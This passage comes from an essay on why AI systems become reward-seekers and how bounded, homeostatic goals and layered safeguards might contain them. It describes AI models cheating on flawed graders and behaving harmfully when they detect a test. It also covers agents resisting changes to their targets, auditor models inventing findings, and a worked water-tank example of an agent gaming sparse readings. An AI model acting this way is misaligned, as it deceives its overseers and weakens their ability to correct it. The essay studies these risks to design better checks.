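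As a rough illustration, suppose training contains 25 rewarded steps, each of which doubles the weight of every strategy that would have earned the reward. Reward-seeking earns the reward in every environment, while each shortcut earns it in only one, but reward-seeking starts with a millionth of a shortcut's weight.

| Environments | Doublings of each shortcut | Doublings of reward-seeking | Final weight of reward-seeking relative to a shortcut |
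|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 25 | One millionth |
| 5 | 5 | 25 | About equal |
| 25 | 1 | 25 | About 17 times as great |

A commenter on *Physics of RL* objected that arithmetic also works in many environments and has nothing to do with seeking reward. The same is true of doing each task honestly, as its designer intended. A variety of environments therefore gives reward-seeking an advantage over honest work only if some graders reward something other than honest work.

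Flawed graders are common enough that Anthropic has studied them. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes how Qi and colleagues trained a version of Claude on the worst-designed tasks they could find. It cheated on graded tasks but still refused to help with a terrorist plot or to escape onto the internet. But it would do such things if the prompt said it would be graded and a grader was clearly visible. The damage was limited, but anyone who could make a request look like a test could trigger the harmful behavior.

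Cheating rates now vary widely between models. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports a benchmark of 25 scenarios from the security company Gray Swan. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8 per cent of the time, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 each cheated 4.1 per cent, and models from several other developers cheated more than 10 per cent. A low rate is welcome, but by itself it doesn't show whether a model aims to do the job or avoids cheating because it predicts that this grader will penalise it.

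### Corrections that the system undoes

A system with a purely built-in standard issues no ratings, so it is safe from this kind of gaming. But if the standard is wrong, the error is hard to find and fix. If training leaves an AI with a limit in the wrong place, as evolution left animals with no defence against a tasteless poison, people have no rating to check or edit. They may learn of the error only from the harm it causes, and then they have to retrain the system with no guarantee that the limit will move.

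A system that restores its own condition may also counteract a correction as it would any other disturbance. When Ashby reversed one of the homeostat's connections, the machine cancelled the change by reversing another, and it would have done the same if an engineer had meant the reversal as a repair. Similarly, if someone opens a window to cool a heated house, the boiler works harder. To cool the house for good, they have to turn down the thermostat, but a built-in standard has no separate setting to change.

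Making a system's standard adjustable isn't always enough. A thermostat can't foresee that someone will turn its dial, but an AI that plans ahead might foresee a change to its standard, and could see that change as a loss by the standard it has now.

### Goals that can be finished

The danger of a represented standard also depends on whether it ever calls for a stop. In *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment*, Pihlakas argues that AI systems should have several goals, each with an ideal value, like an animal's needs for food, water and rest. The agent would score its situation by

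U = −Σ wᵢ (xᵢ − xᵢ*)²

where xᵢ is the present value of a quantity, xᵢ* its set point and wᵢ its importance. Like the drive in homeostatic reinforcement learning, the formula penalises too much as well as too little.

Squaring prevents a surplus in one goal from making up for a shortfall in another. Take an animal that needs ten units each of food and water. If its score simply added the two, twenty units of food and no water would be as good as ten of each. Under the squared formula with weights of 1, twenty units of food and no water score −200, while ten of each score 0. Because exceeding a target also lowers the score, an agent told to make 100 paperclips has a reason to stop at 100, and it can stay idle if its other needs are met. Pihlakas wants limits on caution too, since an agent with an unlimited safety goal might use all its resources to check that it had done no harm.

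An agent that used the formula to correct every small imbalance immediately would run back and forth between food and water and get too little of either. The formula can also understate a large harm spread across many people, unless the agent also measures the harm to the group as a whole. A single deviation of 10 has a penalty of 100, but if a designer splits it among ten people, each with a deviation of 1, the total penalty is only 10. Pihlakas reports having used similar methods in workforce-planning software for 15 years, which is evidence that they can balance competing aims, though not that they would restrain a highly capable AI.

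Pihlakas also expects such agents to accept correction more readily, because an agent at its set points has little to gain from preventing new ones. The formula only partly supports this. Suppose the agent has its 100 paperclips and foresees that its owner will lower the target to 50 and have it recycle the rest. Under its current target, that would bring a penalty of 50², or 2,500, so the agent has a reason to resist as long as resisting brings a smaller penalty. An agent that wanted as many paperclips as possible could lose far more. A bounded goal thus limits the incentive to resist without removing it, and planning only a short way ahead would reduce it further. Pihlakas lists getting agents to accept new targets, without resisting or reverting them, among the unsolved problems.

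Boundedness and explicitness are separate choices. Pihlakas's agent has a bounded goal and computes a score.

| | Bounded | Unbounded |
|---|---|---|
| Represented | Squared distance from set points | Number of paperclips |
| Built in | Watt's governor | Natural selection for reproduction |

Unintended goals may also be bounded. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* suggests giving an AI what it wants when that takes few resources, as long as nobody notices it acting dangerously. The AI would then gain less by taking power from its developers. Reward-seeking is the leading candidate for this approach, but Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* warns that training could equally produce related motives that carry different risks. A motive that grew with every reward could not be satisfied in this way.

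### Proposals from 2026

Several recent proposals would have AI systems regulate themselves more. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applies cybernetics to agents built on language models, which can lose track of their task as notes, errors and partial results pile up. A fast inner loop would keep restating the task and checking for drift. If the agent kept failing to stay within its limits, a slow outer loop would reformulate the goal, break it into smaller goals or consult a person.

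Wang and colleagues trace this arrangement to Ashby's ultrastability. The slow loop in Ashby's homeostat altered its connections but not its limits, whereas theirs can alter the limits. An agent that fails to meet its standard could therefore succeed by adopting an easier one, so asking a person is by far the safest of the three options.

Candia-Rivera (2026), in *Interoceptive machine framework*, takes interoception, the body's sensing of its own condition, as a model for AI. An agent would track quantities such as its energy, temperature and uncertainty, each with a preferred range, and would learn from

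reward = task reward − λ × (cost of leaving those ranges)

where λ sets the importance of the agent's own condition. Candia-Rivera hopes that task success could then not make up for severe internal instability. Subtraction alone doesn't guarantee this. If λ is 2, a task worth 10 still outweighs an internal cost of 4. The cost has to rise steeply enough near the edge to exceed any available reward, or a separate limit has to stop the agent. A machine that keeps itself cool and charged also isn't necessarily doing anything useful for people, and it might count being switched off as a threat to its condition.

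The enactive approach to mind also has supporters in AI. In *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence*, Rafiee and Sutton (2026) separate two questions that are often confused in discussions of autonomy: whether an agent can evaluate its own behaviour, and whether its criteria for success come from itself or from outside. A chess program evaluates its own moves by somebody else's criteria, while a living cell may have its own criteria but no part that applies them. Rafiee and Sutton hold that large language models have no criteria of their own and can't evaluate their outputs without an external signal. The second claim is too strong, because weighting votes by a model's own confidence slightly improves its choice of answers. Self-evaluation is useful to people who want to correct an AI, but self-made criteria are a risk, because an agent whose standard came entirely from its own needs would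 have no reason to accept theirs.

Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, considers rewards that an agent can compute from its own observations. One of them is **empowerment**, the amount of information that an agent's choice of action can carry into the next state. In a grid where every move succeeds, an agent at the centre can reach four different squares, which gives log₂ 4, or 2 bits. In a corner, two moves lead to new squares and two leave it where it is, so there are three outcomes and about 1.58 bits. The agent has a reason to leave the corner, but once it reaches a spot with plenty of options, it may stay there for good. Belikov proposes an environment with scarce resources, where any such spot would eventually run out of them. The agent would then have to keep moving to survive, and empowerment, as a graded reward, would guide where it went.

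These four works are mainly arguments and plans. The agent cybernetics paper offers design principles, the interoceptive paper is a review that proposes measurable requirements, the enactive paper is conceptual, and Belikov outlines three experiments. Simulations have tested some of the ingredients, such as reward from reducing a drive. Self-directed exploration has also been tried in practice. According to IBTimes UK's *David Li's AI Experiment Let the Model Choose What to Explore*, the company Induction Labs let a model choose how to explore a computer's command line, and the model reached up to five times as many different states as one that followed a fixed policy. The company used this experience alone to train a model that predicts how the command line will respond, and that model beat GPT-5.6 Sol on a benchmark of that skill. The exploration didn't need a task score, but judging the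 results still required a benchmark.

### A water tank with three safeguards

For example, an AI agent might run the pumps that fill a town's water tank, with permission to rewrite its own scheduling program. The engineers want the tank about 60 per cent full and the electricity bill low.

They begin with fixed limits that the agent can't reach. An overflow pipe stops the water from rising above 90 per cent, and a float switch on its own circuit starts the pumps if the level falls to 30. Next they add a graded signal, a penalty that a separate computer works out each day:

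penalty = (average squared distance from 60) / 50 + (electricity cost in pounds) / 100

The old program stays 5 points from the target and uses £300 of electricity a day, so its penalty is 0.5 + 3, or 3.5. The agent tries each new program on a simulated tank, picks the one with the lowest penalty, and submits it for a week's trial. The engineers keep the old program as a backup.

The computer reads the water level only at noon and midnight. The agent finds a schedule that fills the tank to 85 per cent on cheap night-time electricity. The level then falls to 60 at noon and 35 in the early evening, and the agent brings it back to 60 by midnight. The bill drops to £180 and both readings are perfect, so the penalty is only 1.8. The level also never falls to the float switch, which the engineers placed to stop the tank from running dry, but at 35 per cent the water pressure is already too low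 for people on upper floors.

The third safeguard is an outside check. During each trial, the engineers put pressure gauges in a changing selection of homes and compare the results with those from the old program. The gauges show the weak evening supply, so the engineers reject the schedule. They then correct the penalty by reading the level continuously. If the level rises and falls steadily between 35 and 85, its average squared distance from 60 is 25²/3, or about 208. The schedule's penalty becomes 4.2 + 1.8, or about 6, which is worse than the old program's 3.5.

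| Part | What it guards against | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Overflow pipe and float switch | Flooding or an empty tank, whatever the program does | Harm within the limits |
| Penalty | Settling for a schedule that is barely acceptable | Anything that its readings leave out |
| Gauges in homes | Schedules that are good only by the penalty | Faults that take more than a week to appear |

If the engineers gave the outside check to another AI, that AI could learn to game its own score. Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, trained models to investigate other models for hidden faults. When they rewarded each investigation by itself, the auditors learned to make up alarming findings or to state conclusions they had not established. Rewards based on comparing two investigations of the same model were more robust. The training also had to include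 models with no planted fault to keep false alarms rare. An AI that inspected the water supply would likewise need practice on schedules without faults.

The engineers should also keep the gauge readings out of the penalty. Otherwise, the agent would start to favour schedules that suited the homes with gauges, and the town would need another check that was kept out of the penalty. If no schedule can meet the target, perhaps because the town has grown, the agent should report this and let the engineers decide whether to change the target or build a bigger tank.
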